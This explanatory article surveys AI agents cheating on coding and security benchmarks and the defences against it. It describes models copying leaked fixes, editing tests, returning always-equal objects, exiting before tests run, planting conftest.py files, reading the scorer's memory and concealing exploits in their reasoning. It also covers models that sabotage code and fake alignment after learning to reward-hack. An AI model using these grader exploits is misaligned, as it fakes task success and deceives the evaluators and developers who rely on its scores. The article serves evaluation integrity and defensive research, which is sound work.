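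One agent found a copy of SWE-bench online that included the hidden tests and the reference fix. Another obtained the hidden test files and wrote the error message they checked for directly into its code. On a task about jq, a data-processing program, an agent could not reproduce the bug because the copy of jq installed in the container was newer than the fix. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem, so it went looking for the solution.

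Cursor then reran the benchmarks with a stricter harness. Before the agent starts, the harness replaces the git history with a single commit, and it restores the original only for grading. It also blocks network access, except to a list of package registries that the agent may need to install software.

| Model | Benchmark | Standard harness | Strict harness | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
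| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0 when Cursor blocked access to the repository history and the web. Opus 4.8's score fell more at its two highest effort settings than at the lower ones.

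Cursor has a reason to play down a rival's score, but its own model's score fell the most on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain says the company does not consider Composer's standard score reliable. The audit does support another Cursor product, since Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code and names the company's own, CursorBench.

### How much the lookups raised the scores

It would be easy to read the 63% as the part of Opus 4.8's score that was fake. If it were, only 37% of the successes would be left, and

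0.37 × 87.1 = 32.2.

The score without lookups should then have been about 32%. It was 73.0%.

We estimate that Opus could solve at least about half of the tasks it had looked up without the lookup. In the standard run, it resolved about 637 of the 731 tasks, retrieving the fix for about 401 of them and solving the other 236 without it. In the strict run, with the history and the web closed, it resolved about 534. Even if those included all 236, the remaining 298 were tasks it had either looked up or failed the first time. It had failed only 94, so at least 204 of the 298 were among the 401 it had looked up. If it solved all of the 236 again and none of the 94, the share is about three quarters.

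An agent may look up a fix to save time or to check an idea it already has, so it might have solved the task without the leak. The retrieval rate shows how often the agent used the leak, but the fall in the score when the leak is closed is a better estimate of how much the leak helped.

The 14.1-point fall is also only a rough measure of the effect of copied fixes. Closing the web removed documentation and other legitimate help too, which may explain some of the fall. But the package registries stayed open, and they distribute later releases that may contain the fix, so agents may still have been able to copy it. Jain calls the network block a "best-effort control".

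*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a study at NVIDIA, also found that looking up fixes raised scores by much less than the frequency of lookups would suggest. The study tested three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual, three times per task, after removing later commits from the containers. With the network open, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next resolved the task in 89.6% of runs, and it used a shortcut to do so in 72.1% of all runs. With the network closed, it resolved 76.9%. Closing the network lowered the three models' scores by 9.4 to 12.7 percentage points.

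The three language models that the study tested also judged these trajectories, by majority vote. In a check on the Qwen trajectories, people agreed with the judges 82.3% of the time on whether a shortcut had succeeded. That agreement is high enough to show that shortcuts were common, but not to measure their rate precisely.

The studies disagree about Opus 4.6. Cursor found that the model's SWE-bench Pro score fell by less than one point in the strict harness. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) removed only the later history, and the model's score fell from 57.45% to 50.58%. They work at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, so the larger fall is not in their employer's interest.

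The instructions may explain some of the difference. Gupta and colleagues' software encourages Claude models to make many tool calls, for example "50+", so that they test their ideas instead of only thinking about them. A model that has to keep issuing commands may be more likely to search the history. Jain also notes that attempts to find the fix became more common when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. Neither study tested this explanation for Opus 4.6, but it suggests that the size of the fall depends on both the model and its set-up.

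### Looking for answers that were no longer there

Closing a leak protects the score, but the agent may still look for the answer. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui tested this with 20 tasks from a private collection for training coding agents, drawn from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed the later commits, purged their remaining data from git's database and blocked the network. Nine models attempted each task three times. They could read files and propose a plan but could not edit the code.

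Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway. Gui ranks the searches by how far they go beyond ordinary engineering. At the lowest level, the agent looks for later commits on other branches or tries to reach the original project online. At the next level, it reads git's internal storage to find commits that no reference points to. At the most serious level, it leaves the repository and searches the whole disk for a newer copy of the source code or the hidden tests.

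DeepSeek V4.1 Flash searched for an existing fix on one Linux task. In its reasoning, it noted that benchmarks often copy a repository at the starting commit and that the fix might still be in there. It found nothing and went back to the problem. GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that the FFmpeg project had fixed the bug and tried to download the corrected file. When that failed, it worked out a fix from the code.

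Agents ran no searches on two tasks, which were to correct an email address in a copyright notice and to add a file-type label to an image format. Gui concludes that difficulty leads agents to search. These two tasks fit that conclusion, but Gui measures difficulty by how much results vary between attempts, and that variation is low for tasks no model ever solves as well as for easy ones.

The study records attempts rather than successes, so it doesn't show how much any score was inflated. Gui thinks the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked the answers. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

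Gui's result for Opus 4.8 is hard to reconcile with Cursor's. Gui found only some queries about installed packages, which are a normal part of the task, since it involved a broken build. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. But Cursor found the same model, at its highest setting, copying from the web in more than half of its trajectories. The tests differ in that Gui's agents had no working internet connection and could not edit code, and Gui counts a plain listing of the full history as honest work. Opus 4.8 may search less when the answer is not easy to reach. Gui's experiment is too small and too different from ordinary use to show that Anthropic has solved the problem.

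### Closing the history and the web

The most thorough way to keep an agent from finding the fix in the repository's history is to give it a repository with a single commit. Cursor and DeepSWE do this. It makes the task somewhat less realistic, because programmers use the history to find out when and why a line changed. Epoch AI instead removes everything after the date of the original issue and keeps the earlier commits, so the agent sees roughly what a maintainer could have seen on that day. Occasionally an earlier commit will still give the answer away, for example when a project has fixed a similar bug before, but the maintainer could have used that commit too.

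The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, also starts its agents with a single commit. According to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS moves the original history to a hidden folder in the same container and restores it for grading. This works only if the agent doesn't search the disk, and Gui saw several models search it. Keeping the original history outside the container until the agent has finished would be safer.

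Another option is to ban the commands that show a repository's history. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation that bans two common git commands of this kind. If an agent's settings don't allow the ban, the evaluators search its trajectory afterwards and count any successful run that used either command as a failure. This is easy to apply to any benchmark, but it produces false fails. An agent that looked up who last changed a function, learned nothing about the fix and then solved the task would get no credit.

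Preventing agents from finding the fix online is harder. Epoch AI allows no network access, which is simple and works when the container already has everything the task needs. Many other tasks need the network. For example, the text-adventure task in Terminal-Bench requires the agent to download a video from YouTube. Even on SWE-bench tasks, the issue may link to a screenshot or discussion that the agent can't open without network access.

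Blocking only some sites keeps more of the web available but leaves gaps. CAIS blocks five GitHub addresses, but Poolside's agents had already tried other sites when GitHub was blocked. Poolside also found that its set-up and grading software needed GitHub to install packages, and agents had good reasons to read other projects' source code there. CAIS acknowledges that its fixes may not stop more powerful models.

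Evaluators can also tell the agent not to look up the answer, which doesn't make the test less realistic. Ludwig and colleagues added an instruction to build the solution independently, without using the original project's later code, future commits or remembered fixes. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the share of runs with an attempted shortcut fell from 58.7–91.0% to 9.4–14.2%. With the instruction and network access, the models scored about the same as they did without network access, or slightly higher.

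That is a surprisingly large effect for a paragraph of text, but it depends on the model following instructions. When Poolside gave a shorter warning to the version of Laguna M.1 most prone to lookups, the lookups became less common but did not stop. Ludwig and colleagues say that an instruction cannot replace a proper sandbox. I expect evaluators to need both an instruction and a sandbox, especially for tasks that require web access.

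None of this removes what a model remembers from training. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested for such memory by revealing the issue descriptions of SWE-bench Verified to models piece by piece, without giving them the repository. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and could recall parts of the actual patch or details of the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is the stronger evidence, because a model that names the right file may have worked it out from the description.

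In the NVIDIA study, the judges still found successful shortcuts in 23.9% to 34.0% of the runs on SWE-bench Multilingual after the later history was removed and the network was closed. Memory may also explain these shortcuts, because the study counts writing down remembered code as a shortcut and the agents had few other sources left.

New tasks avoid the problem, at least until their solutions become public. On DeepSWE, whose tasks are original, the three models in the NVIDIA study attempted shortcuts in 55.5% to 89.1% of runs under the standard instructions, but a shortcut helped them resolve the task in at most 7.7% of runs. Writing new tasks takes work, and DeepSWE has only 113. Gui mentions SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a revision of the existing benchmark by Pujun Zheng and colleagues that removes leftover git data, hidden tests and leaks in the task's metadata.

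### Is it cheating to look up a fix?

Programmers routinely read a project's history and search the web. If a newer version of a library already fixes a bug, copying that fix is usually the right thing to do, and writing a new one wastes time. The agents in these studies were often not told to avoid this. For example, Ludwig and colleagues' standard prompt neither allowed nor forbade outside solutions. It seems unfair to call an agent dishonest for using a fix that was available to it.

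Looking up the fix is a problem for the benchmark whether or not the agent did anything wrong, because people use the scores to predict how well an agent will fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet. Finding an existing fix is a useful skill, but it won't help with those bugs, which have no later commit or merged pull request to find. Jain makes a similar point and accepts that some evaluations should leave the repository history and the web open, as long as the evaluators say so when they report the score.

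What counts as cheating is also unclear, and the studies define it differently, so their rates can't be compared directly. Gui accepts both listing the repository's full history and recalling a fix from training. Ludwig and colleagues count the use of remembered code as a shortcut, and the evaluation with the banned commands rejects even an innocent look at the history.

Adams and colleagues describe a case that is hard to judge under any of these rules. A Terminal-Bench task asked the agent to recreate a program that draws realistic light and shadow. The agent found a well-known small program of the same kind on its author's website and used it as a guide. That program was similar to the answer but not identical to it, and Adams and colleagues decided they could not dismiss this as cheating.

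## Agents that read or replaced the scoring code

Copying a published fix at least produces working code, but METR's June 2025 report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, describes agents that exploited the scoring instead. METR tested models on HCAST, its general set of tasks, and on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems such as making a training program run faster. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST and over 30% on RE-Bench.

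### Sharing a process with the scorer

Suppose an agent has to speed up a Python function that sorts long lists. The scorer imports the submitted function and then goes through three steps:

1. It generates a random list and sorts it with a slow but trusted function. The result is the expected answer.
2. It reads the clock, calls the submitted function on the random list, and reads the clock again.
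3. It compares the submission's output with the expected answer and, if they match, turns the elapsed time into a score.

All the steps run in one process. During step 2, the expected answer is already in one of the scorer's variables, and Python lets a function inspect the variables of the code that called it. The submission can therefore read the sorted list and return it without sorting anything. It returns correct answers almost instantly, but it works only when its caller already has the sorted list.

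The submission can also replace Python's clock function with one that always returns the same time, so that every run seems to take no time. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports that METR found OpenAI's o3 replacing the time function to trick the scorer.

Both exploits work because the scorer relies on code that shares its memory. To prevent them, the scorer can run the submission in a separate process that has no access to the scorer's process, send it only the list, and time the run with the scorer's own clock.

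One RE-Bench task was easier to exploit. The agent had to speed up a program that trains a language model while keeping the resulting weights (the numbers that make up the model) almost unchanged. The scorer timed the program and compared its weights with a reference copy, so an agent could skip the training and copy the reference weights. *Reproducing METR’s RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week replication project, reports that METR saw this kind of cheating in almost every o3 run. In the replication, o3 cheated in all ten runs. Keeping the reference weights where the agent can't read them would prevent this copying.

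In that task, the scoring script is in the agent's home directory, so the agent can read exactly how its work will be scored. Such access is a likely reason for the high rate on RE-Bench. But RE-Bench and HCAST also involve different kinds of work, so the gap between 0.7% on HCAST and 30% on RE-Bench doesn't measure the effect of seeing the scoring code. Measuring that effect requires giving agents the same tasks with and without access.

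### Tasks that an honest agent should fail

Zhong and colleagues made that comparison with ImpossibleBench. Counting cheats is usually slow, because someone has to check whether the agent really did the task each time it passes. ImpossibleBench avoids most of this checking by changing a task's tests so that they contradict the task's description. The agent is told to follow the description when the two conflict, so an honest agent should fail the tests, and Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating.

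In the invented page-counting task, 101 entries at ten per page need 11 pages. A "one-off" change would make 12 the test's expected answer. A "conflicting" change would keep the check for 11 and add another for 12, so no consistent function could pass both.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes. Each of the 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, has both kinds of change. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the reference fix and an empty patch against the altered tests, and removed any change that let either one pass. They skipped this check for LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions for it.

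The agent can read and edit the tests, which it cannot do in SWE-bench. It also gets up to ten submissions, with feedback on failed tests. The instructions forbid editing the tests and tell the agent to stop and explain if a test is wrong.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, o3 passed 49%, and the average for all eight models was 38%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. The methods and the effects of different safeguards should stay relevant longer.

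Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied methods. Some submissions recognised the test's exact input and returned the expected value. Others counted calls, so that the same input could return 11 the first time and 12 the second. Others returned an object with its own equality rule, which Python used in the test's comparison, so the object counted as equal to any expected value. A test could prevent this last exploit by first converting the output to a plain number or string.

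When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only instead restored the scores on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests. This helped most with Opus 4.1, which relied on editing, and did less against code that special-cased the tests or made unequal values compare as equal. The experiment supports SWE-bench's practice of hiding the tests, but it does not cover forgeries such as the conftest.py exploit, which need no knowledge of the tests.

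Another safeguard was to let the agent stop and ask for human help. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's changed much less. Some of the cheating apparently happened because the set-up kept prompting the agent to retry a task it could not finish honestly.

The claim that any pass must be a cheat is slightly too strong. In one of the paper's own examples, from the astronomy library Astropy, the altered test requires an error message to match both the name of a missing attribute and the name of the property that tried to use it. Pytest only checks that each name appears somewhere in the message, so a message that mentioned both would pass, and it might even be more helpful. The check with the reference fix can't catch this because that fix mentions only one name. Zhong and colleagues don't report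 how many tasks have such a loophole.

Carlini works at Anthropic, which helped fund the study along with OpenAI and Google. The study found that newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7 and that OpenAI's models had improved less. These findings favor Anthropic, although the 50% rate for Opus 4.1 reflects badly on the company.

### CAISI's review of old trajectories

Rates were much lower in ordinary benchmark runs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched the trajectories of its own past evaluations and published the results in December 2025. It distinguishes "solution contamination", in which the agent gets information that reveals the solution, from "grader gaming", in which the submission satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

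CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains the method. Three language models each read a trajectory along with the task's score, its intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept detections with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case where cheating appeared to have succeeded.

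| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of trajectories in which cheating succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Cybench consists of hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a secret string called a flag. In CVE-Bench, the agent must instead attack a server through a known vulnerability, but on some tasks the scorer only checked whether the server had stopped responding. GPT-4o passed one of these tasks by flooding the server with random data, without using the vulnerability.

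NIST calls these percentages lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed cases. The percentages also combine models that behaved very differently. CAISI ran five models on 498 SWE-bench tasks, for 2,490 trajectories in all. In five of those trajectories, or 0.2%, a model disabled checks or wrote code for the tests. All five came from o4-mini, so its own rate was 1%.

Failed attempts were more common. According to CAISI, o4-mini edited test files on eight SWE-bench tasks, and the other four models did so on one or two each. These edits didn't affect the results because the harness restores the test files before grading. In another failed attempt, o3 tried to make the tests import a newer version of the library. One method CAISI mentions is adding a file that Python loads automatically at startup. This resembles the conftest.py exploit in the Berkeley audit, but o3 was trying to substitute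 working code rather than forge the results.

### Telling agents not to cheat

In July 2026, Kouremetis and colleagues at the security firm dreadnode reported far more cheating on Cybench. They used the firm's software to run 22 models on 23 of the benchmark's tasks, once under each of three sets of instructions. In the first, they did not mention cheating. In the second, they told the agent to solve the task legitimately, without searching online for the solution or reading the flag from the evaluator's files. In the third, they listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

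Kouremetis and colleagues collected 1,518 trajectories. A language model reviewed each one, and a program searched them for suspicious commands. Where the two disagreed, the model reviewed those trajectories again, and a person settled any remaining disagreements. The researchers excluded 23 trajectories because Grok 4.20 had mostly stopped without trying under the second set of instructions.

| Instructions | Attempts with cheating | Passes | Passes with cheating | Average share of tasks solved without cheating |
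|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 33.0% | 210 | 78 | 26.1% |
| Ban | 18.6% | 204 | 30 | 36.0% |
| Ban with threat of failure | 8.5% | 185 | 11 | 34.4% |

Without a ban, 78 of the 210 passes, or 37.1%, involved cheating. CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all trajectories, not only passes. Measured the same way, the rate here is 78 of 506, or about 15%, roughly fifty times CAISI's.

Several differences may explain this. The models were newer and had a web search tool. The counting rule was also stricter. Any search for a puzzle's published solution counted as cheating, even if it found nothing, so a model that then solved the puzzle alone would still have a "cheated pass". CAISI counted only cases in which cheating led to the solution.

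Most of the cheating was online lookup, like the copied fixes in Cursor's audit. The instructions reduced it from 161 cases with no ban to 25 with the threat. Cases in which agents searched their own machine for the flag or the evaluator's files rose from 15 to 20. That increase is small, but seven of the models involved had not done this without the ban.

Instructions had less effect on o3 in the RE-Bench training task. METR tried several changes to the prompt, but according to the replication project none of them really helped. The replication added a sentence forbidding the agent to copy the reference model, and later tried a longer, clearer prompt with the same ban, but neither stopped the cheating. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced it from ten runs in ten to three. o3 went back to cheating when the prompt dropped that warning and presented the task as a request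 from a colleague.

### How to score a run that contains cheating

An evaluator who finds cheating in a successful run can count the run as a failure, leave it out, or let the pass stand. Each choice can misstate the model's abilities.

Counting runs with cheating as failures can understate a model's ability. With no ban, Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 Cybench tasks, but only eight of them without cheating. Under the simple ban, it solved 20, with no cheating detected. It could therefore solve many of the puzzles it had chosen to look up, and a score of eight would have been far too low. Cursor's stricter rerun of SWE-bench Pro gave similar evidence.

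Counting passes that involved cheating can overstate ability just as badly. On five of the Cybench tasks, in runs without a ban, all 40 passes involved cheating. Under the strictest instructions, models honestly solved two of those tasks a total of nine times, but never solved the other three. Leaving out the runs with cheating doesn't solve the problem either, because cheating was most common on some of the hardest tasks, so the remaining runs come mostly from easier ones.

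In June 2026, METR (2026) ran into this problem while measuring the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%.

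GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In some cases, it put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

| Runs with cheating count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
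|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows why the estimate moves so much. Suppose a model makes four attempts at 20-hour tasks. It passes once honestly, fails once honestly, and passes twice by cheating. Its success rate is 25% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if they are excluded, and 75% if they count as successes. If nothing else affected the curve, the time horizon would be below 20 hours in the first case and above 20 hours in the last.

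Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Excluding the cheating runs left several informative long tasks with no data, which explains the very wide interval around 71 hours.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores and the general trend. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had to approve the post, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

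Publishing separate counts would at least let readers see how much the results depend on the scoring rule. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faulty systems, separates suspicious attempts, deliberate exploits, and exploits that earned the reward. An agent had earlier used a flaw in the environment to run its own code on the grading machine. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also argues against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. It recommends reporting whether the agent could see the scoring code and whether the behaviour continued after the loophole closed.

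### What reviewers miss

All these scoring rules work only if the evaluator can find the cheating. Zhong and colleagues tested this by asking two Claude models to review trajectories that had passed impossible tasks. The models caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on the longer SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, Opus 4.1 made its code prefer outdated settings, as the altered test required, and the reviewer accepted its claim that this was for backward compatibility.

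Kouremetis and colleagues also found that their reviewing model overlooked cheating in trajectories of more than 100 messages, so they added the program that searches for suspicious commands. Such a program can catch a search for a flag file at step 200, but it can't detect when an agent gives a plausible excuse for cheating.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is not enough to find out. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested this on hacking tasks. Models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Opus 4.7 seldom wrote any reasoning when it cheated, because it chooses when to reason in writing.

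Reviewers also mistake honest runs for cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for reward hacking, reports that METR found 18 cases of cheating in 789 runs of GPT-5, or 2.3%. METR's automatic judge missed 16.7% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the honest runs. If those error rates apply to the whole set, the judge caught 15 real cases and wrongly flagged about 35 honest runs. Counting every flagged run as cheating would have given a rate of about 6%. When cheating is rare, people need to check the runs that even a fairly accurate judge flags.

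### Disposition or ambiguous instruction

Some of the behaviour in these studies may be honest misunderstanding. CAISI admits in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its prompts were unclear. They did not tell models that looking up Cybench solutions was forbidden, or that they had to use the named vulnerability in CVE-Bench. One rule banned looking up any further details of the vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the source code. AISI also found models describing their shortcuts as allowed, and thinks some may have been sincere.

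The wording of the prompt can greatly change how often an agent cheats. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt that asked it to pass all the tests, but 1% of the time under a strict prompt that told it to stop if a test was wrong. The loose prompt asked for two incompatible things, so the 92% rate is not proof that GPT-5 is generally dishonest.

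But misunderstanding does not explain every case. GPT-5 still passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks under strict instructions, and o3 ignored a plain ban on copying the reference model. Kouremetis and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen 3.6 Plus found a published solution to a puzzle and noted that it should not read the solution. It read the solution about eighty messages later, after failing to solve the puzzle.

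The threat of disqualification may have worked by making the rule clearer to o3, or by making cheating look like a poor way to get a high score. If the second explanation is right, o3 might cheat again whenever it expects no penalty. The replication doesn't show which explanation is right, and it had only ten runs per prompt.

The rates therefore describe a model in a particular set-up. AISI's rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In the dreadnode study, the same model cheated on 56.5% of tasks with no ban and on 8.7% with the threat of failure. The ranking of the models also changed with the instructions. Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of the 22 models, 65.2%, when the instructions didn't mention cheating, and a rate of zero under the strictest instructions. Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17.4% throughout,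 which was one of the lower rates in the first condition and one of the highest in the last.

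## The same tests used as rewards in training

Instructions can change how often a model cheats, but developers also shape its behavior earlier, during training. They train coding agents largely by reinforcement learning, on tasks much like those in SWE-bench. The agent attempts a task, and hidden tests grade the result. The training software then adjusts the model to make the steps of a passing attempt more likely and those of a failing attempt less likely. It does this however the attempt passed, so an exploit that earns a pass also becomes more likely.

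In one common method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the software compares each attempt with the rest. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, the push that an attempt receives, called its advantage, is roughly

advantage = reward of the attempt − average reward of the group.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a task. If eight pass, each pass has an advantage of 0.5. If only one passes, its advantage is 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94. If none pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. An exploit is therefore reinforced most strongly on a task that the model can't solve honestly, because no honest passes raise the average reward.

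### Passing a test without an answer

Some graders pass a submission if the test run exits with a status of zero. That status only shows that the process ended without reporting an error, and the submission runs in that process and can end it. In the invented page-counting library, the function could end the process with a status of zero as soon as the test with 101 entries called it. The process would end before the test could check that the answer was 11, so the test would record no failure and the grader would report a pass.

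A strict grader counts a missing test result as a failure. SWE-bench's harness does this for most projects. On those projects, a submission that ends the process early would also have to print the missing results to pass.

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that a model had learned during training to exploit the tests by exiting before all of them ran and by making tests skip themselves.

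In another exploit, which OpenAI's models sometimes used in ImpossibleBench, the function returns an object that counts as equal to any expected value. When the test compares the object with 11, the submission's own code determines the result, so the test passes whether or not the function computed 11.

A strict grader compares the value as text instead. The submission can also control how the object is converted to text, but the result must be "11", so the submission still needs the correct answer.

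### Training against a leaky grader

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained models with a grader vulnerable to both exploits, as well as to the conftest.py exploit from the Berkeley audit. They used a strict grader only to check the results. The strict grader runs the submission in a separate process, calls the function on the same inputs and compares the outputs as text. It never starts pytest, so a conftest.py file has no effect.

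They counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of the three exploits, passed the leaky grader and failed the strict one. Neither an exploit in the code nor a failure on the strict grader is enough alone, because the exploit may never run and a correct solution might fail the strict grader for an unrelated reason.

The strict grader still has a gap. Some of the Qwen models' submissions passed it, mostly by hard-coding the answers to test cases.

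Hu and colleagues trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,461 difficult competition problems. In one version, the instructions described the exploits. The models learned to use them even when the instructions prohibited it, although the prohibition made the exploits appear later and less often. The share of submissions that passed the leaky grader rose, while the share that passed the strict grader stayed near zero.

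In the other version, the models first trained on invented documents about the testing software, with no mention of cheating in the instructions. All four models again learned to exploit the grader. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the process early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly used conftest.py.

The models' written reasoning often did not reveal this. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the reasoning behind confirmed hacks and judged that the two Qwen models had hidden or disguised the exploit in about 30% of cases, and that Gemma and Llama had done so in nearly all cases. When the researchers questioned one Qwen model from the first version, it identified the exploits as reward hacking but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

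These conditions strongly favoured cheating, because the researchers gave the models knowledge of the exploits and the problems were so hard for these small models that honest work seldom earned a reward. The experiment shows that training with an exploitable grader can make a model habitually use exploits it knows about, but not how often a model would discover them by itself.

### When the habit spreads to other behaviour

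Hu and colleagues based their design on an Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The Anthropic researchers also taught a model about the three exploits, through documents or instructions, but then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training programme, and the model learned to cheat on them.

More surprisingly, the model also behaved badly in situations unrelated to tests. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and, as a coding agent, tried to sabotage code. This kind of spread from a narrow bad habit to general bad behaviour is called "emergent misalignment". Standard safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but some bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

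Three countermeasures worked: preventing the model from exploiting the grader, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable. With the third, called inoculation prompting, the model still learned the exploits, but the bad behaviour no longer spread to other situations. A likely explanation is that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to see itself as a rule-breaker.

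Inoculation prompting protects the model's wider behaviour but doesn't solve the benchmark problem, because the model has still learned and practised cheating. The study has the same main limitation as the later one. The researchers taught the model the exploits beforehand and chose tasks vulnerable to them, so the result shows what can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

### Passing exploits from one agent to another

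Companies increasingly have several agents work on the same code. Hu and colleagues tested whether a model trained to cheat could pass the habit to models that had received no such training. They gave each of these models several of the cheating model's submissions for other problems as references, then asked it to solve a new problem. The table shows how often selected models produced a confirmed hack after seeing five references.

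| Model that saw the references | References mainly using conftest.py | References mainly ending the process |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The study comes from Meta, which makes Muse-Glimmer and competes with the developers of most of the other models. Muse-Glimmer did worse in another test, in which the cheating Qwen model wrote the plans and revised them after each failure. Muse-Glimmer produced a hack on 15.1% of problems, compared with 2.0% for Claude Opus 5.

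The conftest.py references probably spread more easily because they look like ordinary test set-up that a team might reuse, so some of the copying may have been innocent. A function that ends the whole process is harder to mistake for part of a solution.

GPT-5.5's low rate may not mean it resisted the exploit, because a submission counts as a confirmed hack only if it fails the strict grader. A submission that copies the exploit and also solves the problem isn't counted. In another test, Hu and colleagues let models revise their code after a failed first attempt. GPT-5.5 produced a hack after 14.5% of its failed first attempts with three conftest.py references, and after 24.9% with ten.

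The exploit could also outlast the agent that introduced it. In a chain of agents, each one used passing submissions from the agent before it as references. Hu and colleagues worked out when a small share of hacks should grow along such a chain:

R = k × θ ÷ u.

Here k is the number of references, θ is the chance that an agent produces a passing hack when exactly one reference contains a hack, and u is the chance that it solves the problem honestly when none does. The share of hacks grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. Suppose an agent sees five references and produces a passing hack 6% of the time when one of them contains a hack. If it solves 20% of the problems honestly when none does, R is 5 × 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 1.5, and the share of hacks grows by about half at each step. If it solves 60%, R is 0.5 and the share halves, because honest solutions crowd out the hacks.

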